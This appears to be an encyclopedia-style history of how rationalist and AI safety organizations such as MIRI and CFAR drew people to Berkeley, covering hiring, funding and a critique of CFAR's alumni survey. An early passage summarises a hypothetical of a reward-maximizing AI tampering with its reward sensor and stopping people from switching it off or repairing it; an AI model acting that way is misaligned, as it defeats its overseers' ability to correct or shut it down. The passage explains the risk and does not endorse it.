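# The effort to bring rationalists and AI safety workers to Berkeley, 2016 to 2018

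## Rationalists and AI safety organizations in Berkeley before 2016

Between about 2016 and 2018, some people in Berkeley, California, urged like-minded people elsewhere to move there. They belonged to the rationalist community, a loose network that had formed around the website LessWrong and related blogs, or worked for organizations trying to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Often they did both. Some had jobs to fill, while others ran workshops, wanted to live near friends, opened a community center, or wrote essays arguing for one large community.

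No plan, budget or organizer for a general relocation is known, and "campaign" is a description applied from outside. Particular organizations did pay to bring particular people to California, each for its own purposes. *The SF Bay Area*, a LessWrong wiki page with a short history of the region as a hub for many members of the community and several of its organizations, lists the moves of separate organizations. It also describes "a considerable amount of debate", mostly since 2016 or so, over whether moving there is good for individuals or for the community.

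Berkeley lies on the east side of San Francisco Bay. The Bay Area also includes San Francisco, Oakland and, to the south, Silicon Valley. Several organizations in this history moved to the Bay Area but not to Berkeley.

### The community and its worry about AI

The rationalists wanted to reason better by noticing their own biases, weighing evidence fairly and acting on the result. Their founding texts are blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Yudkowsky wrote many of them for Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson started in November 2006, and used them as the initial content for LessWrong in February 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on a public wiki. Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The two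 movements share some members and funding.

Many in both groups had come to think that advanced AI posed an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Holden Karnofsky, who at the time led the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, set out a fairly moderate version of the worry in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in May 2016. Programmers must turn the goal they have in mind into a formal one, and a capable system will pursue the formal goal. Karnofsky's example is a system that learns by maximizing a numerical reward, as game-playing programs do with the score. If such a system had enough skill and enough access to the world, the surest way to get a high reward could be to tamper with its own reward sensor and then keep anyone from switching it off or repairing it. This would meet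 the formal goal but probably wouldn't be what anybody wanted.

Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, with effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. He did not think a catastrophic accident was especially likely, because he expected people to take precautions. He was moved by the size of the stakes and by how few people were working on the problem. Most of the organizations working on it had ties to effective altruism.

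The oldest of these organizations in the Bay Area was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By its own account, MIRI first aimed to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years Yudkowsky concluded that such a system would not share human values by default, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. From 2013 to 2018 it approached the problem through foundational mathematics and workshops for outside researchers.

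The interest in reasoning was linked to the interest in AI from early on, partly through recruitment. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and spoke of writing a book on rationality to attract them. The LessWrong posts presumably grew out of that idea. In its review of 2009, the institute called LessWrong a key recruitment venue and reported that many participants in its visitor program had first discovered it through the site.

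The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran multi-day workshops on reasoning, was also founded with AI in mind, though many people came to it only for the thinking skills. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered to look for a solution, as the journalist Jennifer Kahn reported in a passage reproduced in Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

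### How the organizations came to the Bay Area

*An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* attributes the hub to "founders' effects" and "funder's effects", meaning that important organizations began there, or stayed there for years, and others gathered around them. The history of the region's two main organizations, MIRI and the charity evaluator GiveWell, fits the funder explanation better. Neither started in the Bay Area, and both gave access to donors as a reason for moving there.

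The Singularity Institute left the Atlanta area on February 2, 2005, according to Timelines. The institute's own news page, quoted on LessWrong, also placed Yudkowsky in the Bay Area "since February", alongside the executive director, Tyler Emerson, and the advocacy director, Michael Anissimov. The page described a move to Silicon Valley, without mentioning Berkeley, to improve contact with donors and cultivate staff and collaborators. That December the investor Peter Thiel began matching donations to the institute, up to a total of $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined its board of advisors. This was the kind of result the institute had hoped for, though the timing does not prove that the move won Thiel over.

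GiveWell's move came eight years later. According to its review of 2012, it decided that year to leave New York for San Francisco and had completed the move as of February 2013. It had five full-time employees and one part-time. In San Francisco it shared an office with Good Ventures, a new foundation. The couple behind the foundation, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, aimed to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes (Karnofsky, 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*).

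GiveWell's *Self-evaluation*, a companion post, gives the reasons for the move. GiveWell wanted to work more closely with Good Ventures. It also wanted to test a guess that Silicon Valley had more wealthy people who had not yet settled on their causes, and a culture friendlier to transparency and "rational altruism". Its network in San Francisco already seemed about as strong as the one it had spent years building in the East. The post does not list AI or LessWrong among the reasons. But GiveWell Labs, an arm of GiveWell that looked into causes beyond its usual charities, later became Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety. A move made to raise money for global health therefore also brought that future funder across the bay from MIRI.

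The institute moved north to Berkeley in stages. In the summer of 2009 it housed 15 LessWrong readers in a big house in Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley. By the start of 2011 its visitors' program seems to have been moving to Berkeley, though the evidence is a LessWrong exchange, *Where in the world is the SIAI house*, in which a would-be guest could not find the address and learned that the arrangements were temporary. By June 2011 the institute was renting a commercial space and an apartment in a building on Shattuck Avenue in Berkeley, according to the announcement *Berkeley monthly meetup, June 11th, 7:00 PM*. LessWrong readers held their meetup in the institute's rented space.

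CFAR's founding can be dated to 2011 or 2012. Timelines dates both its articles of incorporation, under the name Feynman Foundation, and its approval as a tax-exempt charity to July 2011. But in its July 2012 newsletter, MIRI (2012) announced that it was helping to launch CFAR as a separate organization and that CFAR had "recently" received tax-exempt status. The two dates for that status are hard to reconcile, and 2012 is the safer year for CFAR as a working organization under its own name. It settled in the Bay Area mainly because MIRI, its parent organization, was already there.

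At the end of June 2013, MIRI and CFAR took over the third floor of 2030 Addison Street in downtown Berkeley (MIRI 2013). For several months before that, they had shared a "much-too-small office" on the outskirts of the city. The new floor was half a block from a train station and two blocks from the University of California campus, where MIRI hoped to get to know professors and students. Each organization could use the other's space when it held a workshop, and MIRI expected both to gain from contact between their communities.

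### Local groups, group houses and visits

Most readers of LessWrong lived somewhere else. In a city with enough of them, they might form a local group, which usually held regular meetups in a café or someone's living room. Some rented a group house, a shared home whose residents mostly belonged to the community.

The Bay Area group, which others later envied, had members and employers some years before its own organizers thought it had much of a community. In March 2011, Lucas Sloan reported in *Towards a Bay Area Less Wrong Community* that the Berkeley meetup had grown from 7 people to around 40 in about eight months. There would now be two weekly meetings, one in a Berkeley Starbucks and one in Mountain View. Sloan's model was New York, where visitors had found a close-knit set of friends. The conversation in Berkeley was good, but Sloan did not feel much personal connection with the people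 there.

People in other cities generally encountered the Berkeley community online first, and might then make an informal visit. In July 2012, *Berkeley visit report* (EvelynM 2012) described four days that EvelynM, a LessWrong user, spent in the city with a friend from the local group EvelynM organized in Fort Collins, Colorado. The trip began when Shannon Friedman, a counselor in Berkeley, posted on LessWrong offering a spare room to rationalist women. EvelynM wanted to get to know the people around LessWrong, the institute and CFAR, and after a video call Friedman planned the visit around that aim. The people they met included Julia Galef, formerly of New York, who was now working with CFAR. It was useful to have someone like Friedman make introductions, because the organizations were not easy to drop in on. MIRI asked visitors to write first, since its staff kept irregular hours.

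Some visits were part of a formal program with expenses covered. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Salamon (2009) invited LessWrong readers to stay with the institute and work on projects such as papers on AI risk, improvements to the LessWrong wiki, or popular writing. The institute would pay for room, board and, where necessary, airfare, but no further stipend. Salamon sought capable people who aspired to rationality and cared about existential risk, and urged those who were hesitant to apply anyway. A software developer from Sweden commented on the post that they had spent five weeks of vacation at the 2009 summer program, then returned to the house to look for a programming job in the Bay Area, apparently with success. The developer planned to donate some of the salary and to take part in the institute's projects more easily. This is about the clearest early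 account of a blog reader visiting and then relocating, but it comes from an enthusiast, and people who went home unimpressed had less reason to comment on a recruitment post.

From 2011, short courses on reasoning also brought people into the community. The institute ran a week-long "minicamp" that spring and a longer boot camp over the summer. Salamon (2012), in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, advertised three more minicamps, all in the Bay Area, to participants "from around the world". These developed into CFAR's workshops. Timelines lists seven in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015. By 2016 some workshops were aimed specifically at AI researchers. Aslanides (2016), in *Bay Area I*, recalled being invited, with all expenses paid, to one held that August, and arriving a week early to see the area.

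Some of this activity did not bring people to California. CFAR held its first European workshops in Britain in November 2014. Through its MIRIx program, MIRI gave money and support to groups of researchers around the world so they could run their own local workshops.

### Money and employers by 2016

The change in the middle of the decade was mostly in funding. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts, adds up the budgets of groups explicitly working to reduce existential risk from AI. It puts total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, about $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016. Two organizations, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, did nearly all the work in 2014. Two years later, more than 50 organizations had some program in AI safety. The sums were still small compared with later funding. *An overview of the AI safety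 funding situation* puts funding for 2024 at about $111 million, roughly seventeen times the 2016 figure, though the comparison is loose because it counts grants by funder.

The annual doubling probably overstates how fast the field grew. The figures for companies rest on a guess of $300,000 per researcher, so a person who left a nonprofit for a company could appear to multiply the spending without any more work getting done. Several key researchers made that move in 2016. Many of the fifty organizations were probably university teams with a single grant, rather than employers that a newcomer could apply to. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced 37 such teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, to share about $7 million over up to three years. The money came from Elon Musk, who had pledged $10 million, and from Open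 Philanthropy. The organizer, the Future of Life Institute, was in Boston, and the teams were spread across the world.

Some of the new money did go to Berkeley. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority for 2016, and in July it granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. That December Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes a larger grant to the university of $5,555,550 over five years for a new center under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Russell thought the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year if fully funded, about as much as MIRI spent in total. Open Philanthropy hoped to make it easier for researchers to take up the subject, and estimated a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million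 a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

OpenAI, then a new nonprofit research company across the bay in San Francisco, had perhaps the equivalent of one person working on safety. Jobs in the field remained very scarce. At the end of 2016, MIRI was still the largest technical safety group in the world, with seven research fellows.

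## MIRI's hiring and the case for living near safety work

The most obvious reason to move to Berkeley was a job there. MIRI tried to hire researchers throughout the period, and from late 2017 it seems to have had more trouble finding suitable applicants than money. But even its most ambitious plan called for only about ten new researchers in two years.

### From mathematicians to engineers

MIRI's March 2016 job advertisement, *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference*, was for a researcher who would spend several years building software that could prove theorems about software much like itself. MIRI offered up to $3,500 toward moving to the Bay Area, help with a visa, and a public transit pass. It expected the project to be largely independent, but seems to have assumed that the researcher would live nearby.

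By that autumn MIRI had seven technical research staff and seven research contractors. It planned to grow to between 13 and 17 staff and then probably stop. MIRI staff said in a public Q&A in October that they hoped to double the research team within a year or two (MIRI, 2016). The researcher Jessica Taylor described the ideal recruit as someone who could take a difficult philosophical problem and turn parts of it into mathematics. Few people can do this, and MIRI also wanted recruits who shared its taste in problems.

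In 2017 MIRI also began looking for programmers. According to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might well arrive sooner than they had supposed. They wanted engineers who could quickly build and test safety ideas. MIRI called for applicants in its *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The advertisement, *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings*, offered paid internships of two or three months that might lead to staff jobs. Applicants had to know the basic ideas of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, and to accept less than the market rate. MIRI intended to try out many more people than it would keep, and it hired one person from that summer's trials.

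In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017), and people who had profited from cryptocurrency gave generously. MIRI received about $5.85 million in grants and donations that year, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) aimed to hire around ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. It was now generally happy to pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed, and was no longer interested in using internships as its main way to recruit.

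MIRI named five research hires for 2017, but the researchers on its machine learning agenda left on good terms for other projects. The team therefore grew less that year than MIRI had budgeted for.

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) names three additions for 2018: Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer. In September, MIRI (2018) had also introduced Buck Shlegeris as a new hire, but the annual list omits Shlegeris, perhaps because MIRI counted that hire under the previous year.

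| | Research staff | Spending for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2016 | 7 | $1.73 million |
| End of 2017 | about 11 | just under $2.1 million |
| End of 2018 | about 14 | just over $3.75 million |
| End of 2019 | 19, with another due in February 2020 | about $6 million |

MIRI gave the headcounts for 2016 and 2019. The two counts in between come from subtracting the additions it reported after December 2017, so they could be off by one or two. The 2019 count includes someone on a six-month trial.

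Some of the extra spending came from being in Berkeley, where few offices were large enough and available when MIRI needed one. MIRI spent about $300,000 securing, renovating and fitting out a new office, including paying for the space from November 2018, though it could not move in until January. Legal costs for staff visas were also higher than expected.

It is less clear how many of the new engineers had to move, because MIRI did not report where the four were living when it hired them. Before joining, Jesse Liptrap had worked at Google and UC Berkeley, Nick Tarleton at the search startup Quixey, Shlegeris at PayPal and Triplebyte, and Weinstein-Raun at Cruise Automation. All of these are or were Bay Area employers, so some of the four may have changed jobs without moving.

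### What Soares told possible recruits

In November 2018 MIRI published *2018 Update*, its fullest appeal to software engineers. Nate Soares, its executive director, endorsed the text and wrote much of it, with help from other staff. Soares (2018) explained that good engineers from many backgrounds could now speed up MIRI's new lines of research. Earlier work had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician.

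The aim of both the old and the new work was what Soares called "deconfusion", making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which students today can understand through clear concepts developed since. Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming", as applied to AI, were still muddled concepts. The new projects involved writing software, much of it in Haskell, to test intuitions about them.

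Recruits needed roughly the ability of a high-end Google programmer, but not a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience. Pay was more flexible than people expected from a nonprofit, and MIRI valued weekends and vacations. But Soares warned that the job would be "a pretty terrible deal" for anyone who only wanted a job.

The location requirement is a single sentence near the end. People had to be "physically in Berkeley" to work on the projects that MIRI found most exciting, and MIRI offered "pretty great relocation assistance" without stating an amount. Not everybody had to live there. MIRI had research associates elsewhere, and a contractor in Canada whom it considered full-time staff had just taken charge of its digital infrastructure. Kmett joined in 2018 but didn't move to Berkeley until 2019. For its older, more mathematical research, MIRI (2018) advised candidates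 to start by discussing the problems online or in a local MIRIx group, which they could do from another continent.

As next steps, Soares suggested talking to a staff member, attending a workshop, taking an internship or applying, and did not advise anyone to move first and look for work afterwards. The closest Soares came to arguing for living nearby was a remark about people who find MIRI's outlook weird at first and come to accept it after months or years of exposure. Soares recommended that they try some reading, some workshops, or "just hanging out with folks in or near MIRI". Such contact is a real advantage of living in Berkeley if the outlook is correct, but if it is wrong, long exposure to people who hold it could lead someone to adopt a mistaken view, as Soares acknowledged.

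### Unpublished research and being on site

The same post announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep the results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Part of the reasoning was that MIRI's results could be dangerous. Soares contrasted two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound for each number, so that the user knows how large the rounding error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's results turned out like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. A good theory of alignment might likewise help someone build more powerful AI, and MIRI did not think it could tell in advance which kind of result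 it had.

The policy also had reasons to do with how people work. Some researchers shied away from ideas whose risks they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Writing for outsiders took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders got much from half-formed ideas. These reasons all rest on the researchers' own impressions, which are weak support for a policy that made their output much harder to judge.

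Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate recruits, raise money, and get useful feedback from visitors and from scholars elsewhere. It would also be less helpful to outside researchers working on the same problems. Previously, a mathematician abroad could come to MIRI's attention by reading a result and extending it in public. The new projects mostly closed that route, so in this respect the policy strengthened the case for being on site.

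MIRI's secrecy excluded anyone who didn't work there, wherever they lived, so a programmer two streets from the office had no more claim to the results than one in Melbourne. If anything, secrecy reduced the benefit of living near MIRI researchers, since they could say less about their work over dinner. Soares also did not present secrecy as the reason for requiring people to be in Berkeley.

One passage makes the post awkward to cite in support of a large hub. Soares observed that solitary or geographically isolated people had often done early-stage scientific work, perhaps because they did not have to keep translating new ideas into other people's language. Soares also credited "relatively small communities" with many such advances. These observations support having a dozen colleagues work together in seclusion, but they hardly support having their friends move in nearby.

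### The argument from scarce talent and changing jobs

A broader argument for living near this work can be put together from MIRI's posts and from mingyuan (2020), in *Location Discussion Takeaways*. mingyuan worked at MIRI but was giving a personal opinion, during the pandemic, on whether rationalists should leave the Bay Area. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Few people can do the work.
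2. Those who can do it get more done if they meet their colleagues in person.
3. Employers and collaborators need to trust each other, and they build trust most easily face to face.
4. People change jobs between neighboring organizations, and take their knowledge and contacts with them.
5. So a capable recruit is worth more in Berkeley than elsewhere.

MIRI's record gives fairly good evidence of scarcity. It had money and a public target, but it added only three researchers in 2018. It ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops that year for programmers and computer scientists, which by November had yielded one full-time hire and about ten good prospects. Many people were interested. The summer program that MIRI ran with CFAR drew more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. But MIRI lacked people who met its own standard, and it had already lowered one part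 of that standard by adopting research that depended less on shared taste. Other employers may have found the same candidates suitable, and several workshop participants went on to join other safety organizations.

The evidence is more mixed on whether colleagues need to meet. MIRI (2019) reported that Kmett had been very helpful to have around after moving to Berkeley, especially on engineering projects. But one of MIRI's better-known papers of the time, on how a trained AI system might come to pursue goals of its own, had three outside collaborators among its five authors. Vaniver, a LessWrong user who moved to the Bay Area in October 2016 to work for MIRI, had laid the groundwork for reviving the website while living in Austin, Texas. In a comment on mingyuan's post, Vaniver recalled flying to reunions and winter gatherings, and said that these meetings mattered. By 2020 Vaniver no longer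 worked for MIRI, and described doing private research "made possible by the concentration of people in the Bay".

MIRI clearly believed that it learned more about candidates in person than on paper. Weinstein-Raun came to MIRI through a workshop, and Tarleton attended its first summer program before being hired. But these events lasted only days or weeks. They are good evidence for paying people to visit, but they don't show whether a candidate gains more by living in the city for a year.

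The claim about changing jobs has the most concrete support, though it comes from only two people's careers. mingyuan reported that she and Oliver Habryka, who helped revive LessWrong, had each worked at four rationalist or EA organizations, though not the same four. She thought this was possible only because the area had a critical mass of people. Both were unusually well connected, and nobody seems to have counted how often other staff changed jobs. Vaniver suggested that people in a more scattered community might have changed jobs anyway, moving to a new city each time.

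MIRI's hires in 2019 fit both views. Evan Hubinger had interned at OpenAI, across the bay, and Jeremy Schlatter had been an engineer there. But Rafe Kennedy came from the Effective Altruism Hotel, a residence in England for people working on effective altruist projects, and Seraphina Nix was finishing a degree at Oberlin College in Ohio.

The conclusion that a recruit is worth more in Berkeley is an inference from all of this. Nobody compared similar researchers who did and did not move, and there were probably too few of them to do so.

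### Safety employers on each side of the bay

The argument about changing jobs works only if there are other jobs to take. In late 2018 Soares counted four dedicated technical alignment teams in the world, three of them in the Bay Area. MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (Stuart Russell's group at UC Berkeley, founded in 2016) were in Berkeley, and OpenAI's safety team was in San Francisco. The fourth team, at Google DeepMind, was in London.

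Berkeley also had CFAR and some smaller employers. AI Impacts, founded in 2014 under Katja Grace, studied when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. It was a tiny group housed at MIRI but funded separately. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, founded in 2017, supported other people's research and gave MIRI $200,000 in grants that year.

OpenAI, founded in December 2015, was much bigger, with around 100 employees by March 2019, but only some of them worked on safety. Open Philanthropy, whose work went back to 2011, was in San Francisco as well. In the spring of 2018 it was hoping to hire several research analysts (Open Philanthropy, 2018). It also advertised for specialists in alignment research, AI forecasting and AI governance.

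The Berkeley groups did work together. In February 2017, MIRI and Russell's center advertised a joint summer internship (MIRI 2017), and the following summer their interns attended a research workshop together. Anna Salamon had roles at both MIRI and CFAR, and CFAR handled much of LessWrong's administration.

These jobs were a reason to live in the Bay Area, but not specifically in Berkeley. MIRI advertised that downtown San Francisco was 30 minutes away by train. Someone who lived in San Francisco or Oakland could have worked for any of these organizations, and switched between them, without moving.

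### Hires and everyone else

It is also an argument for moving the people these organizations hire. It gives someone who writes software for a bank in Chicago, and intends to keep doing so, no reason to do the same work in Berkeley. Vaniver, who did move for a job, would not have gone to the Bay Area "except to work at an org like MIRI". Yet some people drew a much wider conclusion. One LessWrong contributor called moving there one of the best things a person could do to reduce existential risk, partly because it gave people a chance to work at "aligned organizations".

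One reply is that useful projects can start between people who would never have met through a job application. mingyuan reported that Habryka thought he probably wouldn't have started the new version of LessWrong without knowing Vaniver socially. Vaniver remembered Habryka settling on the project at a New Year's party, and agreed that living in the same city had made it easier, but wasn't sure that video calls would have worked much worse. LessWrong mattered a great deal to this community, but it was the only such example mingyuan felt confident giving.

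A second reply is that if MIRI were the only employer and the only source of friends in a remote town, staff who quit would lose their friends along with their jobs, so they might stay when they ought to leave. mingyuan quoted Adam Scholl, who thought the Bay Area gave people better "lines of retreat", because a programmer could find other well-paid work there without needing a new social circle. This seems right, and it gives an employer a good reason to choose a large city with an existing community. But it doesn't follow that any particular outsider should pay Berkeley rents to make that community larger.

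Vaniver also pointed out that, although having all the organizations in one place helps them get work done, a healthy local group near every major university and technology center helps them recruit.

The objection mostly stands. The jobs were a good reason to spend time in the Bay Area for people with a realistic prospect of working in AI safety, but anyone else needed a different reason to move. People could test that prospect cheaply through a workshop or an internship, since MIRI was paying.

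### What became of the plan

MIRI came close to its target. By December 2019 it had eight more research staff than two years before, with a ninth due in February, and it intended to add about ten more by the end of 2021. Soares saw steady progress in the research, but it was slower than expected, and he was disappointed not to have more exciting results. The research program MIRI began in 2017 had been a reasonable bet for the engineers who moved to Berkeley, or stayed there, to work on it, but in December 2020 MIRI announced that the program had largely failed and would no longer be MIRI's main focus.

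By then MIRI was "very seriously considering" a move to another country, most likely Canada, or to another part of the United States, according to an employee's comment on mingyuan's earlier post, *The rationalist community's location problem* (2020). The main candidates were the area around Toronto and rural New Hampshire. When mingyuan and her housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire.

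In the end MIRI kept its base in Berkeley, but in the summer of 2023 it shifted its focus to public communication and AI governance. After MIRI (2024) set out the new strategy, one reader wondered whether a staff recruited largely for technical skill could make the change. As of 2026, MIRI wants to warn the world about the danger of superintelligent AI and argues for a moratorium on its development.

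MIRI is still hiring but insists less on where people work. In its June 2026 advertisement *Technical Governance Researcher*, MIRI offers $120,000 to $200,000 and says it prefers someone in the Berkeley office. It would prefer a policy advisor to be in Washington, DC.

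## CFAR workshops as a route to Berkeley

People without a job offer from MIRI or a neighboring organization could still get to know the Berkeley community by paying to attend a CFAR workshop. CFAR sold the workshops as training in reasoning, but when it surveyed its alumni, probably about 65 said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR.

### What a workshop was

CFAR's standard introductory workshop lasted about four and a half days, according to *Upcoming CFAR workshop September 30th to October 4th SF Bay* (2026), which advertises an updated version. Participants lived on site and took classes in techniques such as "goal factoring", or working out what an activity is for and whether something else would achieve the same goals better. They also spent many hours talking to each other and to the staff.

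A CFAR workshop usually cost $3,900. For one held outside Prague, a participant recalled in *CFAR Workshop in Hindsight*, this covered meals, five nights' lodging and transport from the city. Effective altruists who needed a discount could often get a large one. *September CFAR Workshop*, an undated notice on LessWrong, gives the same price for a group of about 25, with limited financial aid. CFAR used some of the fees to keep itself running between workshops. It now charges between $1,900 and $4,900, depending on the participant's income, and says the fees also pay for about half of its operating expenses.

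CFAR ran five workshops between February and early May 2017, more than in any full year of the recent past. They averaged 23.3 participants, compared with a historical average of 26.4, according to CFAR's newsletter for the second quarter (CFAR 2017). Filling that many seats in a short time had been hard.

Most workshops took place in the Bay Area, though in 2017 CFAR also held one in Seattle and two in Prague. It was looking for a permanent venue, and the leading candidate that summer was a former bed and breakfast in the woods about 90 minutes north of Berkeley. CFAR acquired a venue in February 2018. Someone could fly in for a workshop and go home without seeing much of Berkeley.

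CFAR ran workshops for AI researchers, a three-week summer program that MIRI funded, and a workshop on AI safety strategy. These were generally free for participants.

### From a workshop to a move

*Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017), published that January, gives the fullest accounts of how a workshop could lead to a move. One describes Stephanie Zolayvar, who in 2014 was a software engineer at Google in Seattle and donated to charities that worked mostly on global poverty. She attended a workshop that September, then a training workshop for mentors, and then volunteered at several more. There she met people who worked directly on the problems she had been donating to, and she began to think she could do the same. In mid-2015 she left Google and moved to the Bay Area to look for such work, glad to be closer to the friends she had made. She later joined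 Arbital, a startup building a website for discussing complex topics. She thought she would probably still have been in Seattle without CFAR.

Zolayvar had no job waiting for her, but other alumni went more or less straight to MIRI. Benya Fallenstein had collaborated with MIRI while studying at the University of Vienna, and MIRI had discussed hiring her, but she could not bring herself to leave her doctoral program. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, she talked with a CFAR staff member and worked out what was bothering her about leaving. She decided it could be fixed and made plans to take the job. Scott Garrabrant was a graduate student in mathematics at UCLA when he attended the summer program in 2015. He then finished his doctorate in five months to start at MIRI sooner. He thought that without the program he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken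 an academic post instead.

In all three cases, the workshop brought someone already interested in the work into close contact with people who did it for a living. CFAR's staff also had close ties to the employers. In a single quarter of 2017, one staff member left for a research job at MIRI and another for an operations job at OpenAI.

Participants also had many reasons to come back. CFAR held a reunion every August, ran advanced workshops for alumni, and took alumni as volunteers. Eric Rogstad, who attended in June 2014, met his future co-founder at Arbital at that year's reunion. The 2017 newsletter went to alumni everywhere, but an alumnus in Chicago would have had to fly in for nearly all the events it listed, which included a talk night, a secular Seder, study groups on existential risk, a meeting about shared housing, and meetings of a "Welcome Committee".

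CFAR picked these cases to show its influence, and the estimates of what would have happened otherwise are the alumni's own guesses. The workshops also didn't lead everyone to Berkeley. Members of the Boston group came home from workshops between 2011 and 2013 and became much more active there. Several of them started a group house called Citadel, which supplied volunteers to the Future of Life Institute. Four of the institute's five founders were CFAR alumni, and one of the four, Victoria Krakovna, later joined DeepMind's safety team.

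In *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* (2016), Open Philanthropy credited CFAR with some success in attracting and developing talented people to work on causes such as AI risk, and called more of this "pipeline-building" a valuable goal. It had doubts about CFAR's management, but understood that the 2015 summer program had been fairly good at recruiting staff for MIRI.

### The 2017 Impact Report

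CFAR tried to count such cases more systematically. It sent all its alumni a survey in May 2016 and an updated version in June 2017. The survey asked whether they thought their dealings with CFAR had increased their positive impact on the world and, if so, what they were doing differently and how CFAR had contributed. Dan Keys led the analysis, according to CFAR's year-end newsletter (CFAR, 2017). CFAR (2017) published the results as its *2017 Impact Report* that December, during its annual fundraiser.

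CFAR had 894 alumni in June 2017, and about 450 of them answered. CFAR staff read each set of answers and credited the person with an "increase in expected impact" if three things seemed to be true:

1. The person's current path was high-impact.
2. It was substantially better than the path they had been on before.
3. CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

The path did not need to have produced results yet, as long as the person was taking concrete steps. Donors had to give at least $5,000 to effective charities or plan to give 5% of their income. CFAR also added a few people after talking to them.

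The count came to 159 people, or 18% of all alumni and about 35% of those who replied. Donors were the largest category, at 32. Another 28 were working toward a career in technical AI safety but had neither a job in the field nor a record of relevant work, and 27 were on some other path that CFAR associated with effective altruism. Fifteen had worked at or with MIRI, 13 had worked for CFAR or its summer programs for students, and 19 had worked for other effective altruist or AI organizations. Seventeen had led or helped to run local groups or events, and eight were contributing in other ways.

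CFAR then compared the 159 with the other survey respondents. Of the 159, 29% reported that they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, against 7% of the others. The LessWrong wiki page on the Bay Area cites this result in its account of how the region became a hub. CFAR also found that 35% of the 159 had recently volunteered or attended an alumni workshop, against 7% of the others.

The report does not give the size of the comparison group, but subtracting 159 from about 450 respondents leaves about 291, which is enough to estimate roughly how many people moved.

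| | People | Share who moved because of CFAR | Estimated number who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited with an increase in impact | 159 | 29% | 46 |
| Other respondents | about 291 | 7% | about 20 |
| All respondents | about 450 | about 15% | about 66 |

Many alumni did not reply. If they had moved at the same 7% rate, there would be about 30 more, for a total just under 100. They were probably less attached to CFAR than those who replied, so the true number is more likely to be closer to the count from the replies alone than to 100. The estimate covers the whole Bay Area and everyone who had moved by June 2017, including people like Zolayvar who moved before 2016. It also depends on people's own sense of why they moved.

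### Why the ratio does not show that moving helped

People CFAR credited with an increase in impact were about four times as likely to have moved as the rest. Someone deciding whether to move would instead want to compare people who moved with people who did not. On the estimates above, CFAR credited about 70% of those who moved with an increase in impact, and about 29% of those who did not. This is still a big difference, but it could have arisen in several ways even if moving made nobody more useful.

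One possible distortion is that CFAR's staff counted certain jobs as impact, and many of those jobs were in the Bay Area. If all 28 people in the MIRI and CFAR categories had moved because of CFAR, only 18 of the other 131 (14%) would have moved, and the ratio would drop from 4:1 to 2:1. The real effect must be smaller, because some of MIRI's collaborators lived elsewhere and some staff were already local. This may not be a distortion, since people who moved to do MIRI's research did become more useful if that research was valuable. But the survey cannot be evidence of the research's value, because CFAR assumed it when scoring.

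Committed people may also have been more likely both to move and to score well. In a hypothetical example, 100 of the 450 respondents are very committed, and CFAR approves of the paths taken by 80 of them and by 79 of the other 350. If 55% of the committed group and 3% of the others move, and moving has no effect on anyone's score within either group, then 46 of the 159 people with an increase in impact (29%) would have moved, compared with 19 of the remaining 291 (7%). These are the same percentages as in the report.

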